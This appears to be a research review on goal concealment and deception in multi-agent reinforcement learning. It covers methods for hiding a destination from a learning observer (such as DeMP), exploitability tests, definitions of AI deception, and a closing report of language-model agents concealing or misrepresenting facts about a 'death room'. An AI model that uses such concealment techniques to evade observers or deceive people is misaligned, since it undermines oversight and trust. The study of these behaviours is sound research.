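An agent may have to follow a planned path closely as well as arrive on time. Controllers usually keep an agent on its path by correcting every deviation, which makes the destination easier to infer. *Quantifying Trade-Offs Between Stability and Goal-Obfuscation* (Wang, Guralnik and Dixon, 2026) studies an agent that must stay within a set distance of its path while an observer estimates its goal, the goal's size and the arrival time. The observer keeps many guesses, gives more weight to those that fit the agent's movement, and occasionally replaces the poor ones.

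Wang and colleagues define a privacy margin, b, from a lower bound on how far the observer's estimate is from the truth. Each new observation can reduce the margin, and so can each replacement of guesses. Let D be the largest combined reduction that their analysis allows for in one update. The theorem holds for any starting margin b of at least β, where β is greater than D. There is then always a movement after which the new margin is at least

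(1 − D/β) · b

with probability at least (1 − δ₁)(1 − δ₂). The two δ's are the chances that the bounds on the two kinds of reduction fail. For example, if D = 3, β = 15 and both δ's are 0.01, an agent with a margin of 15 can keep at least 12 after the next update with a probability of about 98%.

The theorem assumes that the agent controls its velocity directly, apart from a disturbance of limited size, and that the observer's measurement errors follow a normal distribution. The agent also has to know the state of the observer's estimate, which a real opponent would not share. The guarantee covers only one update, so in the example the margin could fall from 15 to 12 and the theorem would no longer apply at the next step. The theorem also leaves out the requirement to stay near the path.

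That requirement limits how much the agent can do to hide. Their controller mixes a movement along the planned path with a hiding movement towards the centre of the observer's current guesses about where the agent is. The observer learns least from a new measurement there. Suppose the agent may stray 3 metres from its path, disturbances can move it 0.05 metres per step, and the centre of the guesses is 10 metres from the path. The agent can then put a weight of at most (3 − 0.05)/10, or about 30%, on the hiding movement.

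Wang and colleagues simulated a 75-second journey of about 53 metres with two versions of the controller. When the two aims conflicted, one version gave priority to privacy and the other to staying near the path.

| Priority | Time with too little privacy | Time too far from the path |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy | 7.03% ± 0.97 | 5.46% ± 1.98 |
| Staying near the path | 8.24% ± 0.87 | 0% |

Giving priority to privacy reduced the exposed time by only 1.2 percentage points, and the reported ranges overlap, but the agent spent about 4 seconds of the journey outside its permitted distance. The table shows that strict tracking sacrificed little privacy in this simulation, but it doesn't show how much either controller concealed, because it doesn't include an agent that makes no attempt to hide.

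## Does learned concealment survive an adversary that keeps learning?

Concealment that relies on a fixed habit stops working once the adversary learns it. In a test with 400 journeys past the same learning observer, an agent that kept changing its behaviour stayed hidden longer than the other agents, but pursuers still caught it more often as the observer improved. A team that covers every landmark in the same way, whichever is the target, should be safe in principle because its positions don't reveal the target. Two studies have trained new adversaries against teams that had finished training in physical deception, but neither reports how often the new adversaries reached the target.

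### When a trick becomes a signal

Suppose an agent has two equally likely goals, one on the left and one on the right, and always takes its first step towards the wrong one. An observer that expects honest movement guesses wrong every time. But if the observer learns the real goal after each journey, it can count how often the first step was misleading. Starting from even odds, after ten journeys it would estimate an 11/12 (92%) chance that the next first step will point away from the goal. The misleading step then reveals the goal almost as clearly as an honest one would.

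If the agent instead tosses a coin for its first step, whatever its goal, counting doesn't help the observer.

*From Legible to Inscrutable Trajectories* (2026), which plans robot movements for several observers at once, raises the same problem with repeated deceptive motions. It suggests that the agent keep updating a model of the observer and use it to pick unexpected decoys or to switch from a decoy to an ambiguous route.

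### Four hundred journeys past one observer

Cao and colleagues tested how long a single agent could keep hiding its destination from an observer that learns. The agent crossed a grid of 49 by 49 or 100 by 100 squares, with large obstacles and five candidate goals. It could move in eight directions. It received 100 points for reaching its real goal and lost 1 point for each straight step and √2 points for each diagonal step.

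The observer was a neural network with memory. Before the test, it learned to recognise goals from the shortest paths of an honest agent. In each episode it saw the first 40–60% of the agent's path and gave a probability to each goal. Afterwards it received the whole path and the real goal, and adjusted its weights once to reduce

−log P(real goal | path).

The agent received the observer's prediction. Each run lasted 400 episodes, and the researchers repeated the experiment 100 times.

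They compared their method with four other agents: an honest agent, the ambiguity model, DEAM and a "naive" agent that updated its policy after every episode using the observer's latest prediction. The ambiguity model did fairly well at first, because the observer had trained only on honest paths. But it kept to much the same route, which the observer learned to recognise. The naive agent also lost its advantage, even though it was learning too. By the last episode, the observer identified the real goal early in the journey for all four agents.

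According to Cao and colleagues, the naive agent fails because it adapts to the observer it has just faced, which has changed by the next episode. This lag can build up. If the observer's weak spot moves 1 unit after every episode, and each update closes a fifth of the agent's distance from the old weak spot, the agent is 1 unit behind after the first episode, 1.8 after the second and eventually 5. If the agent could predict the weak spot's next move and add it to each update, it wouldn't fall behind.

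### Adapting the starting point

The method that Cao and colleagues propose, Deceptive Meta Planning (DeMP), changes the agent's policy at two speeds. Its reward adds a bonus for deception to the ordinary reward for the journey:

bonus = (1 − P(real goal)) · r(goal).

If r(goal) is the 100 points for arriving, lowering the observer's probability from 0.9 to 0.2 is worth 70 points before discounting, as much as 70 straight steps. The agent therefore has a strong incentive to take detours.

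The loss to minimise in episode k is

Lₖ = −E[total reward] + λ · KL(prediction ‖ uniform).

The last term, weighted by λ, is zero when the observer gives each of the five goals a probability of 20%. It penalises confidence in a false goal as much as in the real one. The bonus alone would favour misleading the observer, so when the real goal's probability is already below 20%, the bonus favours lowering it further while the last term favours raising it back towards 20%.

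Let θ₀ be the policy's weights at the start of a block of M episodes. The method then repeats four steps:

1. The agent plays an episode and receives the observer's prediction.
2. It adjusts its weights: θₖ₊₁ = θₖ − α·∇Lₖ(θₖ), with α = 0.001.
3. After M episodes, the program changes the starting weights: θ₀ ← θ₀ − β·∇L_M(θ_M)·∂θ_M/∂θ₀, with β = 0.0001.
4. The next block begins from the new θ₀.

The main experiments used M = 2. The factor ∂θ_M/∂θ₀ measures how a change in the starting weights affects the weights after M updates. The third step therefore searches for starting weights from which the agent will do well after adapting, even if they don't give the best policy at the outset.

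Cao and colleagues also argue that the method anticipates how the observer will learn. Let φ₁ be the observer's weights after its next update. In their analysis of a one-episode block, the full gradient contains the term

(∂L/∂φ₁) · (∂φ₁/∂θ₀),

which captures how the agent's path affects what the observer learns, and how that in turn affects the agent. By following this gradient, the agent could avoid paths that teach the observer too much.

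However, the algorithm's update leaves out this term. The code also ignores second derivatives, which amounts to setting ∂θ_M/∂θ₀ to 1. To calculate the missing term, the agent would need to know the observer's weights and how the observer learns. An earlier method called LOLA does shape its opponent's learning, but it assumes access to the opponent's policy parameters (*A Survey and Critique of Multiagent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2018).

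DeMP's advantage over the naive agent may therefore have a simpler cause than anticipation, which is that its more varied paths make the observer's past experience less useful. DeMP goes back to a slowly changing starting point every two episodes, and its paths became more varied over time, while the naive agent's stayed close together. The experiments don't separate the effect of varied paths from that of anticipation.

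### How well it worked

Throughout the 400 episodes, the observer assigned the real goal a lower probability under DeMP than under any other method. DeMP also kept the observer uncertain for more of each journey. Its paths were slightly longer, which Cao and colleagues attribute to continual exploration. They plot these results but don't state the probabilities or path lengths in the text.

Cao and colleagues also ran a pursuit test like Lewis and Miller's, with pirates that relied on the observer's predictions. The pirates moved at the same speed as the agent and started from random positions. The researchers froze the agents and observers after 50, 200 and 400 episodes of learning and ran 100 trials for each combination. The pirates caught every kind of agent more often as the observer gained experience. DeMP had the lowest capture rate at each stage and the slowest increase, so it slowed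 the loss of concealment but didn't prevent it. With 100 trials, a capture rate near 50% has a standard error of about 5 percentage points, so small differences between methods could be due to chance.

The results also depended on M, the number of episodes per block. With M = 1, the method did about as well as the naive agent. Intermediate values gave fairly stable concealment, while large ones made the agent slower to adjust its starting point and required more computation.

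The paper is unclear about how often the agent's goal changed. According to one part of its appendix, the program draws a new goal at the start of every episode, but according to another, it chooses one of five pairs of start and goal at the start of each experiment. If the goal changed every episode and the agent revealed nothing, a well-calibrated observer would give the true goal a 20% probability. If the goal stayed the same for 400 episodes, the observer could learn to name it without looking at the path, and no route could hide it from a good learner. DeMP's success would then depend on confusing this particular observer network.

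### What the agent needs to know

The agent receives the observer's full prediction after every episode. A real adversary would have no reason to share it, and could send false predictions if it knew how the agent used them. The theory behind DeMP rules this out by assuming that if the observer reports a lower probability for one path than for another, it also believes that path is less likely.

In physical deception, the team could get a rough substitute by watching whether the adversary heads for one landmark or hovers between them.

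The observer was also limited because it updated only once per episode, based on the latest journey. An observer that stored all 400 journeys and retrained on them might recognise tactics the agent had used before. Cao and colleagues leave richer observers and teams of agents to future work.

### Drawing a policy at random

Lowe and colleagues made an earlier attempt, in 2017, to stop agents from relying too heavily on their opponents' habits by training ensembles of policies. Each agent had K sub-policies, each equally likely to play in any episode, so its opponent faced several kinds of behaviour. Each sub-policy had its own replay buffer, and training maximised the average return over the random choice of sub-policies. To speed up learning, teammates used the same policies within an episode instead of choosing separately. The paper gives K as 3 or 2 for the other games in this test but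 doesn't give it for physical deception.

Giving the team an ensemble of policies reduced the time that a single-policy adversary spent at the target by 4%, and reduced the time that a more capable ensemble adversary spent there by 20%. The comparison used adversaries that had finished training, so it doesn't show what a new adversary could learn about a team with or without an ensemble.

Randomising is the principled answer to a learning adversary because the adversary can learn how often the team uses each sub-policy, but can't predict which one it will use next. Suppose a team has two sub-policies. In the first, agent 1 always goes to the target and agent 2 to the decoy, and in the second they swap roles. An adversary could beat either one alone by following the right agent. If the team chooses between them by tossing a coin, and the agents' movements are otherwise alike, following agent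 1 leads to the target only half the time. The agents must share the coin toss, because if each tossed its own, they would go to the same landmark in half of the episodes.

Equal probabilities aren't always best. In the next example, with invented scores, the adversary can prepare for only one of the team's two plans.

| Team's plan | Score if the adversary prepared for plan A | Score if it prepared for plan B |
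|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 |
| B | 0.5 | 0 |

A team that always uses the same plan scores 0 once the adversary has learned it. If the team uses plan A half the time and plan B the other half, the adversary does best to prepare for A, and the team scores 0.25. If the team uses A one third of the time and B two thirds, it scores 0.33 whichever plan the adversary prepares for.

Policy-space response oracles (PSRO) calculates such probabilities. As *COvolve* (2026) explains, PSRO plays every stored policy of one side against every stored policy of the other and records the scores in a table. It uses the table to work out how often to play each policy, then trains a new opponent against that mixture and adds it to the collection. *Game-Theoretic Robust Reinforcement Learning Handles Temporally-Coupled Perturbations* (2023) describes a version that trains new policies for both sides and stops when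 it estimates that neither can gain by changing. In the worst case, this can take exponentially long.

### Testing a team against a new adversary

The most direct way to find out whether concealment will last is to freeze the team's policies and train a new adversary against them. Milani and colleagues define a team's exploitability as

max U(team, new adversary) − U(team, original adversary),

where U is the adversary's performance and the maximum is over every policy it could adopt. In practice, researchers train one new neural network until it stops improving. If training misses the best reply, the test makes the team look safer than it is.

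Low exploitability isn't the same as good concealment. The table shows the formula's results for the one-move game with landmarks 1 unit apart, using the adversary's reward in the maintained code.

| Team's behaviour | Original adversary | Its reward | Best possible reward | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covers both landmarks, agent 1 always on the target | Waits at the midpoint | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
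| Covers both landmarks, roles drawn at random | Waits at the midpoint | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Both agents go to the target | Follows them | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last team hides nothing, but its exploitability is zero because its original adversary already takes full advantage of it. The new adversary's reward is therefore a better measure of concealment than the change in reward.

Milani and colleagues ran this test on their decision-tree teams in physical deception. The teams whose trees they had built jointly were the least exploitable at all three tree sizes. The test didn't include the original neural-network team, but in a separate comparison that team covered both landmarks in 92–93% of episodes against three kinds of tree-based adversary it hadn't trained with, compared with 90% against its original opponent. Its coverage fell to 79% against the weakest adversary, which rarely reached the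 target. The team therefore still covered the landmarks fairly well against unfamiliar opponents, but none of those opponents had trained to exploit it.

Li, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Minimax Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient*, did test neural-network teams against new adversaries. They compared MADDPG with M3DDPG, a version that prepares each agent for worse behaviour from the others. When it trains agent i, M3DDPG shifts every other agent j's action by

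εⱼ = −α · ∇Qᵢ,

where the gradient is taken with respect to agent j's action. This is a small step in the direction that lowers agent i's predicted return fastest. With α = 0, the method is ordinary MADDPG.

Li and colleagues froze each trained team and used DDPG to train an adversary from scratch, rewarding it with the negative of the team's reward. In physical deception, the M3DDPG team kept a higher reward than the MADDPG team. But they warn that a smart enough adversary may easily infer the target from a fixed team's first moves. They also acknowledge that M3DDPG prepares agents only for small changes in their opponents' actions, so an opponent with a very different strategy could still defeat them.

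The learning curves are hard to interpret as a measure of concealment. The team's agents observe the adversary, so an adversary rewarded for lowering the team's reward might learn to disturb their movements and draw them away from the target. The team's reward could therefore fall even if the adversary hasn't worked out where the target is.

Training against one kind of adversary may also give false confidence. *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning by Mutual Information Regularization* (2023) found that several defences worked against the adversaries used in training but failed against worst-case ones. Its own method, which trained without an adversary, was more robust. These tests didn't involve a hidden target.

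### A hider that was hard to exploit

In *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training*, Czempin and Gleave (2022) ran a similar test in Simple Push, a related one-on-one game. One player knows which of two landmarks is the target, and the other has to infer it. They made the game zero-sum and trained both players together for 25 million steps. They then froze one player and trained a new opponent against it for up to 50 million steps. They did this for five trained players, with three new opponents for each.

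In the ordinary game, the new opponents did no better than the original ones on either side. The researchers then added a channel through which the players could send each other any of 50 meaningless signals. A new informed player could now earn almost twice the return of the original one. A new seeker needed about 20 million steps just to match the original seeker, and ended up only slightly better. Czempin and Gleave suggest that the seeker is easier to exploit because it has to watch its opponent to find the target, which lets the opponent mislead it.

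The seeker became much harder to exploit when it trained against two informed players instead of one. Training against 4, 8 or 16 brought no clear further benefit, perhaps because the game has only a few broad strategies. So a learning adversary may not need much variety in training to resist simple tricks.

The informed player's resistance is encouraging, but it may have had little reason to hide its goal. Its reward has the same form as the lone agent's in the one-move game, where hiding gains nothing. A player that heads straight for the target while a seeker already follows it would also be hard to exploit. Czempin and Gleave measured returns, not what the seeker could infer, so we can't tell from their experiment whether the goal was well hidden or the original seeker had already found it.

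## What do these experiments show about strategic reasoning?

A team can hide its target without reasoning about its adversary, so successful hiding has two possible interpretations. On the strong reading, the agents' networks represent what the adversary believes about the target, and the agents move to keep the adversary uncertain or mislead it. On the weak reading, the agents learned to cover the landmarks because doing so earned more reward during training, and this habit happens to conceal the target. Most of the evidence from physical deception fits the weak reading, but researchers have not yet run most of the tests that could settle the question.

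### A rule that ignores the adversary

With two agents and two landmarks, the team can hide its target perfectly if agent 1 always goes to the first landmark in its observation and agent 2 always goes to the second. Each agent receives ten numbers but needs only the two that give its own landmark's position. A better rule would assign the landmarks to make the journeys shorter. Each agent would then need six of the numbers, but still not the position of the target or the adversary.

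The adversary affects what the team learns, because covering the decoy helps the team only if the adversary reacts to it. Lowe and colleagues write that their method requires explicitly modelling how other agents make decisions. But this modelling happens during training and covers the other agents' actions, not their beliefs. After training, the agents may keep only the resulting rule for how to act.

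In the 25-step game, a team can sometimes score higher by hiding its goal imperfectly. If the agent nearest the target goes straight there, the team earns reward sooner but may give the target away. The better choice depends on how the adversary will react, so a model of the adversary could help here, even though covering doesn't require one.

The 2017 networks had no memory, which seems to favour the weak reading but doesn't rule out a model of the adversary's belief. A team agent couldn't learn about a particular adversary during an episode, because it couldn't remember how the adversary had responded to an earlier feint. But the adversary had no memory either, so its next move depended only on the current positions, all of which the team agents could observe. In principle, a team agent's network could compute from those positions alone what the adversary would infer.

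Ghiya and Sycara provide clearer evidence for the weak reading. Their adversary followed a script, so it had no beliefs to manipulate, but the team still learned to mislead it by stopping short of the target. Reward can produce this kind of behaviour whenever an opponent reacts predictably, whether or not it believes anything.

### What small decision trees can reproduce

The decision trees that Milani and colleagues built jointly for the team show how simple a covering policy can be. The trees covered both landmarks in 76% of episodes, compared with 90% for the original networks. Each tree applies at most four tests to an observation, and each test compares a single number, such as the horizontal distance to a landmark, with a cutoff. The tree therefore sorts all possible observations into at most 16 groups and assigns one action to each group.

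Milani and colleagues also measured which inputs the trees relied on, averaging over five of their ten runs. In the jointly built teams, the first agent's tree relied mainly on the second landmark's position, and the second agent's tree relied mainly on the first landmark's position. This looks much like the simple rule above, with one landmark assigned to each agent. The separately built trees relied mainly on the target's position.

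The jointly built trees covered the landmarks in 76–79% of episodes against each of the five kinds of adversary, as we would expect if covering them were a habit. The original networks were less consistent, and covered the landmarks least often against the weakest adversary. The more likely explanation is that this adversary moved to places where the team had seldom met an adversary in training, and the team coped badly. It is less likely that the agents recognised the adversary as harmless and so had less reason to cover the decoy, because a network without memory has little chance to recognise this.

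However, the trees learned by copying a trained network's choices, not from reward. They show that simple rules can reproduce most of the team's success, but not that the network uses such rules. The remaining 14 percentage points could come from finer steering or from a response to the adversary that the trees missed.

### Rewarding agents for predicting beliefs

Some researchers have built agents that fit the strong reading by design. Aitchison and colleagues argue that to deceive another player, an agent must model what that player believes, including how that player will interpret the agent's actions. Their agent calculates how each action would change the other players' beliefs about its role. The calculation assumes that they update their beliefs by Bayes' rule and know which policies each role might follow. It stops at second-order beliefs, which are beliefs about what someone else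 believes.

Oguntola, Campbell and colleagues (2023), in *Theory of Mind as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, tried a related idea in physical deception. Theory of mind is the ability to infer what others believe, want or intend. They added a layer to each agent's network that explicitly represents the agent's beliefs, such as the probability that each landmark is the target, and trained this layer on the correct answers. Some agents also had to predict the other agents' beliefs and received a bonus for accuracy.

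Their game differs from the usual one in several ways:

- Nobody is told the target at the start. The team agents observe a weighted sum of their distances from it, with random weights between 0 and 1, while the adversary has to infer it from the others' movements.
- Each agent also forms beliefs about those weights.
- The episode ends early if the adversary reaches either landmark. According to the text, the adversary earns a bonus at the target and a penalty at the decoy, both larger if it arrives sooner. The printed formula reverses the two signs.

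The reward for an agent that predicts beliefs is

r = r_task + λ · r_ToM, where r_ToM = −(1/K) · Σ CE(Bᵢ, bᵢ).

Here K is the number of agents, bᵢ is agent i's belief about the target, Bᵢ is the prediction of that belief, and λ sets the weight of the bonus. CE is cross-entropy, which grows as the prediction gets worse. The formula uses mean squared error instead for beliefs about weights, which are continuous numbers.

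The bonus rewards an agent for predicting the adversary's belief correctly, whether or not that belief is true. Taken literally, it even works against hiding, because it is higher when the adversary is confident, rightly or wrongly, than when the adversary is unsure. If the agent predicts perfectly, the cross-entropy is 0 when the adversary is certain of a landmark and ln 2, or 0.69, when it is at even odds between two landmarks. Any incentive to hide has to come from the ordinary task reward.

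Oguntola and colleagues trained one side at a time, switching every 100,000 steps. The table gives average rewards per episode over five training runs with two landmarks.

| Explicit beliefs | Who predicts others' beliefs | Team reward | Adversary reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nobody | 1.89 | −15.32 |
| All agents | Nobody | 2.21 | −15.17 |
| All agents | The team | 2.76 | −17.78 |
| All agents | The adversary | 1.64 | −14.01 |

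When the team predicted beliefs, its reward rose by 0.55 and the adversary's fell by 2.61, compared with agents that only stated their own beliefs. The adversary's drop is much larger than the reported spreads of about 0.3, while the team's gain is close to its spread of 0.44. When the adversary predicted beliefs instead, it gained 1.16 and the team lost 0.57.

Deception may have improved, but we can't tell from the rewards alone. The adversary's network output its belief about the target, so the researchers could have measured how often that belief was wrong, but they report only rewards and a short description of each side's behaviour. The agents that predicted beliefs sometimes swapped landmarks during an episode. This might confuse an adversary, but it might also help the agents find the target, which they don't know at the start.

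The team with no explicit beliefs is more informative about the two readings. Its agents already drifted towards different landmarks, so ordinary training produced covering without belief prediction.

Giving agents a model of other agents doesn't always help. *Probabilistic Recursive Reasoning for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2019) tested agents that consider how others will respond to their actions. In competitive games, these agents beat several other methods, though not MADDPG, and they did particularly badly in physical deception.

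### Inferring a goal from play

The learner that Mao and colleagues studied controls both team agents and infers the adversary's reward while playing against it. Its program alternates between two steps:

1. It looks for a reward function that makes the adversary's recorded moves as probable as possible.
2. It adjusts its estimate of the team's own reward function so that the resulting policy earns more of the reward the team actually receives.

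After 50 rounds, the researchers computed policies for both sides from the inferred rewards and scored them with the true rewards. The adversary averaged −19.53 per episode, compared with −18.91 when both sides knew their rewards from the start. The difference is small relative to the reported spreads of 2.0 to 2.5, and the team's score was also close to its baseline.

Even if the team can work out what the adversary wants, the adversary may not be able to work out the target from the team's play. The team can see the target throughout, and the adversary's objective is the same in every episode, so evidence about it accumulates. But the target changes from one episode to the next, and the adversary normally has only 25 steps to identify it. If the team moves the same way whichever landmark is the target, watching for longer won't help the adversary.

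Mao and colleagues acknowledge that several reward functions can explain the same behaviour, so similar scores don't prove that the algorithm found the adversary's true reward function. The experiment does show that an algorithm can recover enough of an opponent's objective to play well against it, which is one part of strategic reasoning. But the algorithm does this during training, so the result is not evidence that the agents' own networks do it.

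### Tests that would separate the two readings

Four tests could help to distinguish a covering habit from a model of the adversary's belief.

| Test | Expected from a habit | Expected from a model of the adversary | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give the team fewer agents than landmarks | The team misses the target or chooses decoys predictably | The team covers the target and varies its decoys | Lowe and colleagues used equal numbers |
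| Replace the adversary with one that can't see the team | The team keeps covering | A team with memory stops once it notices that the adversary doesn't react | Lowe and colleagues did not try it |
| Replace the adversary with an unfamiliar one | The team's tactics stay the same | The team adapts its tactics | Milani and colleagues measured coverage, not tactics |
| Probe the team's networks | No usable estimate of the adversary's belief | An estimate that affects how the agents move | Only a related game without an adversary |

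The first test would show whether the team uses the target at all. In the one-move game with two agents and three landmarks 1 unit apart, a team that covers the target and a random decoy scores 0.5. A team that ignores the target and covers any two landmarks misses the target by 1 unit a third of the time, an average of 0.333. The adversary can stand in the centre, 0.577 from every landmark, so that team scores 0.577 − 0.333, or about 0.24. A score well above 0.24 against a capable adversary would therefore rule out a habit that ignores the target. It wouldn't prove the strong reading, because a team can cover the target and a random decoy without modelling the adversary.

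A second version of the blind-adversary test would train the team against a blind adversary from the start, so covering both landmarks would not help hide the goal. If the team still covered both, the behavior would have some other cause, such as how the agents divide up the journeys.

The closest thing to a network probe is *Do deep reinforcement learning agents model intentions?* by Matiisen, Labash and colleagues (2018). They studied MADDPG agents in cooperative navigation, another of the 2017 tasks, in which three agents must cover three landmarks without an adversary. For each time step, they trained a linear readout to predict, from one agent's hidden layer, which landmark each of the other agents would end up covering.

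Predictions of the other agents' destinations from the first hidden layer were right 50–70% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing, and were above chance from the first step. They were also better than predictions from the raw observations, so the network had made this information easier to extract. This suggests that even networks without memory can represent something like another agent's intention. But representing a destination isn't the same as representing a belief, and the study didn't test whether the agents used the information.

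The same study found that agents formed strong habits. In one training run with standard MADDPG, agent 3 covered landmark 3 in 99% of the episodes in which the team covered every landmark. The researchers then paired each agent with two partners that always went to fixed landmarks. Agent 3 covered the remaining landmark 78% of the time when it was landmark 3, but only 5% or 2% of the time, depending on which, when it was one of the others. Randomly changing the order of the agents in each training episode largely fixed the problem, while training with ensembles did not.

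Favouring one landmark is a weakness in cooperative navigation because the agents can't adjust to new partners. In physical deception, the same habit would hide the target perfectly from any adversary, so agents that adapt poorly to others could look like skilled deceivers.

Probing a team agent for the adversary's belief would be harder, because the 2017 adversary does not output one. Researchers could train a separate model to estimate the target from the positions the adversary sees. They could then check whether the team agent's hidden layer predicts that estimate better than the raw observations do. To show that the agent uses the information, they would also have to alter it inside the network and see whether the agent moves differently.

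### Does covering the landmarks count as deception?

Whether the team deceives its adversary depends on the definition of deception. Liu and colleagues use a broad one from military theory, "the distortion of perceived reality", which includes hiding the truth as well as showing something false, so covering would count. *AI Deception* (2023) requires a system to cause false beliefs systematically in order to promote some outcome other than the truth. Luring the adversary to the decoy would meet this requirement, but covering wouldn't, because an adversary that gives the goal and the decoy even odds has no false belief.

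*AI Deception* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2025) gives a more formal definition with three conditions: the receiver's action benefits the sender, the action is rational given the receiver's belief, and that belief doesn't match the sender's. None of them requires an intention to deceive. A team that covers both landmarks arguably meets all three, because the adversary's hovering benefits the team, hovering is reasonable when the two landmarks seem equally likely to be the goal, and the adversary is unsure of something the team knows. But Chen and colleagues also describe deception as inducing false beliefs, and covering both landmarks doesn't change the adversary's belief.

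Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, define deception in a way that researchers can test through behaviour. One agent deceives another about a claim if it intentionally causes the other's decision, the other falsely believes the claim, and the first agent doesn't believe it. An agent believes a claim if it acts as though it had observed the claim to be true, and would have acted differently had it observed the claim to be false.

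In the example game, a defender is strong 90% of the time and weak 10% of the time, and an attacker wants to attack only a weak defender. The defender gets 2 points for avoiding an attack and 1 for taking the action that suits its type, which is to defend if strong and retreat if weak. If the attacker attacks only when it sees a retreat, a weak defender gets 2 points for defending and 1 for retreating, so it defends. The defender then defends whatever its type, and the attacker never attacks. This counts as deception when the defender is weak, because the attacker acts as though the defender were strong.

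Under this definition, the same team behaviour in physical deception can be classified differently depending on how the adversary responds. Suppose the team covers both landmarks and the adversary initially considers each equally likely to be the target. If the adversary hovers in the middle, it isn't acting as though either landmark were the target, so it has no false belief. If it chooses a landmark at random and happens to choose the decoy, it acts exactly as it would if it had observed that the decoy was the target, so it has a false belief. The test for intention is easy to pass. If the adversary were certain to stay away from the target, the team would lose nothing by sending both agents there, so its reason for covering the decoy is the effect on the adversary.

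A behavioural definition like this can't settle whether the strong or the weak reading is correct, since a team with a fixed habit can satisfy it. In *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI*, Starace, Baumgaertner and Soule (2026) use much the same definition to classify research by risk, partly because it requires no claims about an algorithm's mental states. They put Aitchison and colleagues' belief-manipulating agent in the lowest of four risk levels. The agent works only in a closed game with a fixed set of players and actions, and any harm ends with the round.

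### Hiding with and without a reward for it

Training in physical deception rewards the team for keeping the adversary away from the target, and Strouse and colleagues rewarded concealment more directly. These experiments show that such rewards can lead agents to hide their goals, but not whether agents would do so without them.

Studies of language models address that question more directly, because researchers can put a model in a game without first training it to hide anything in that game. In *Four Bridges* (2026), some language-model agents had private knowledge about a "death room" that other agents might enter. Their behaviour differed between models, even within the same family. GPT-5.6 Terra behaved honestly most often, while Claude Sonnet 5 mixed honest and deceptive behaviour in 24% of its runs. In 27% of its runs, GPT-5.6 Luna steered others away from the room without saying why.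 *Four Bridges* counts this as honest.

*AgentDecept* (2026), a test of language models that use software tools, also counts silence as deceptive concealment only if the agent knew the missing fact and the fact matters enough that omitting it would give the user a false understanding. By analogy, a covering team would not meet this standard, because it only leaves the observer unsure.
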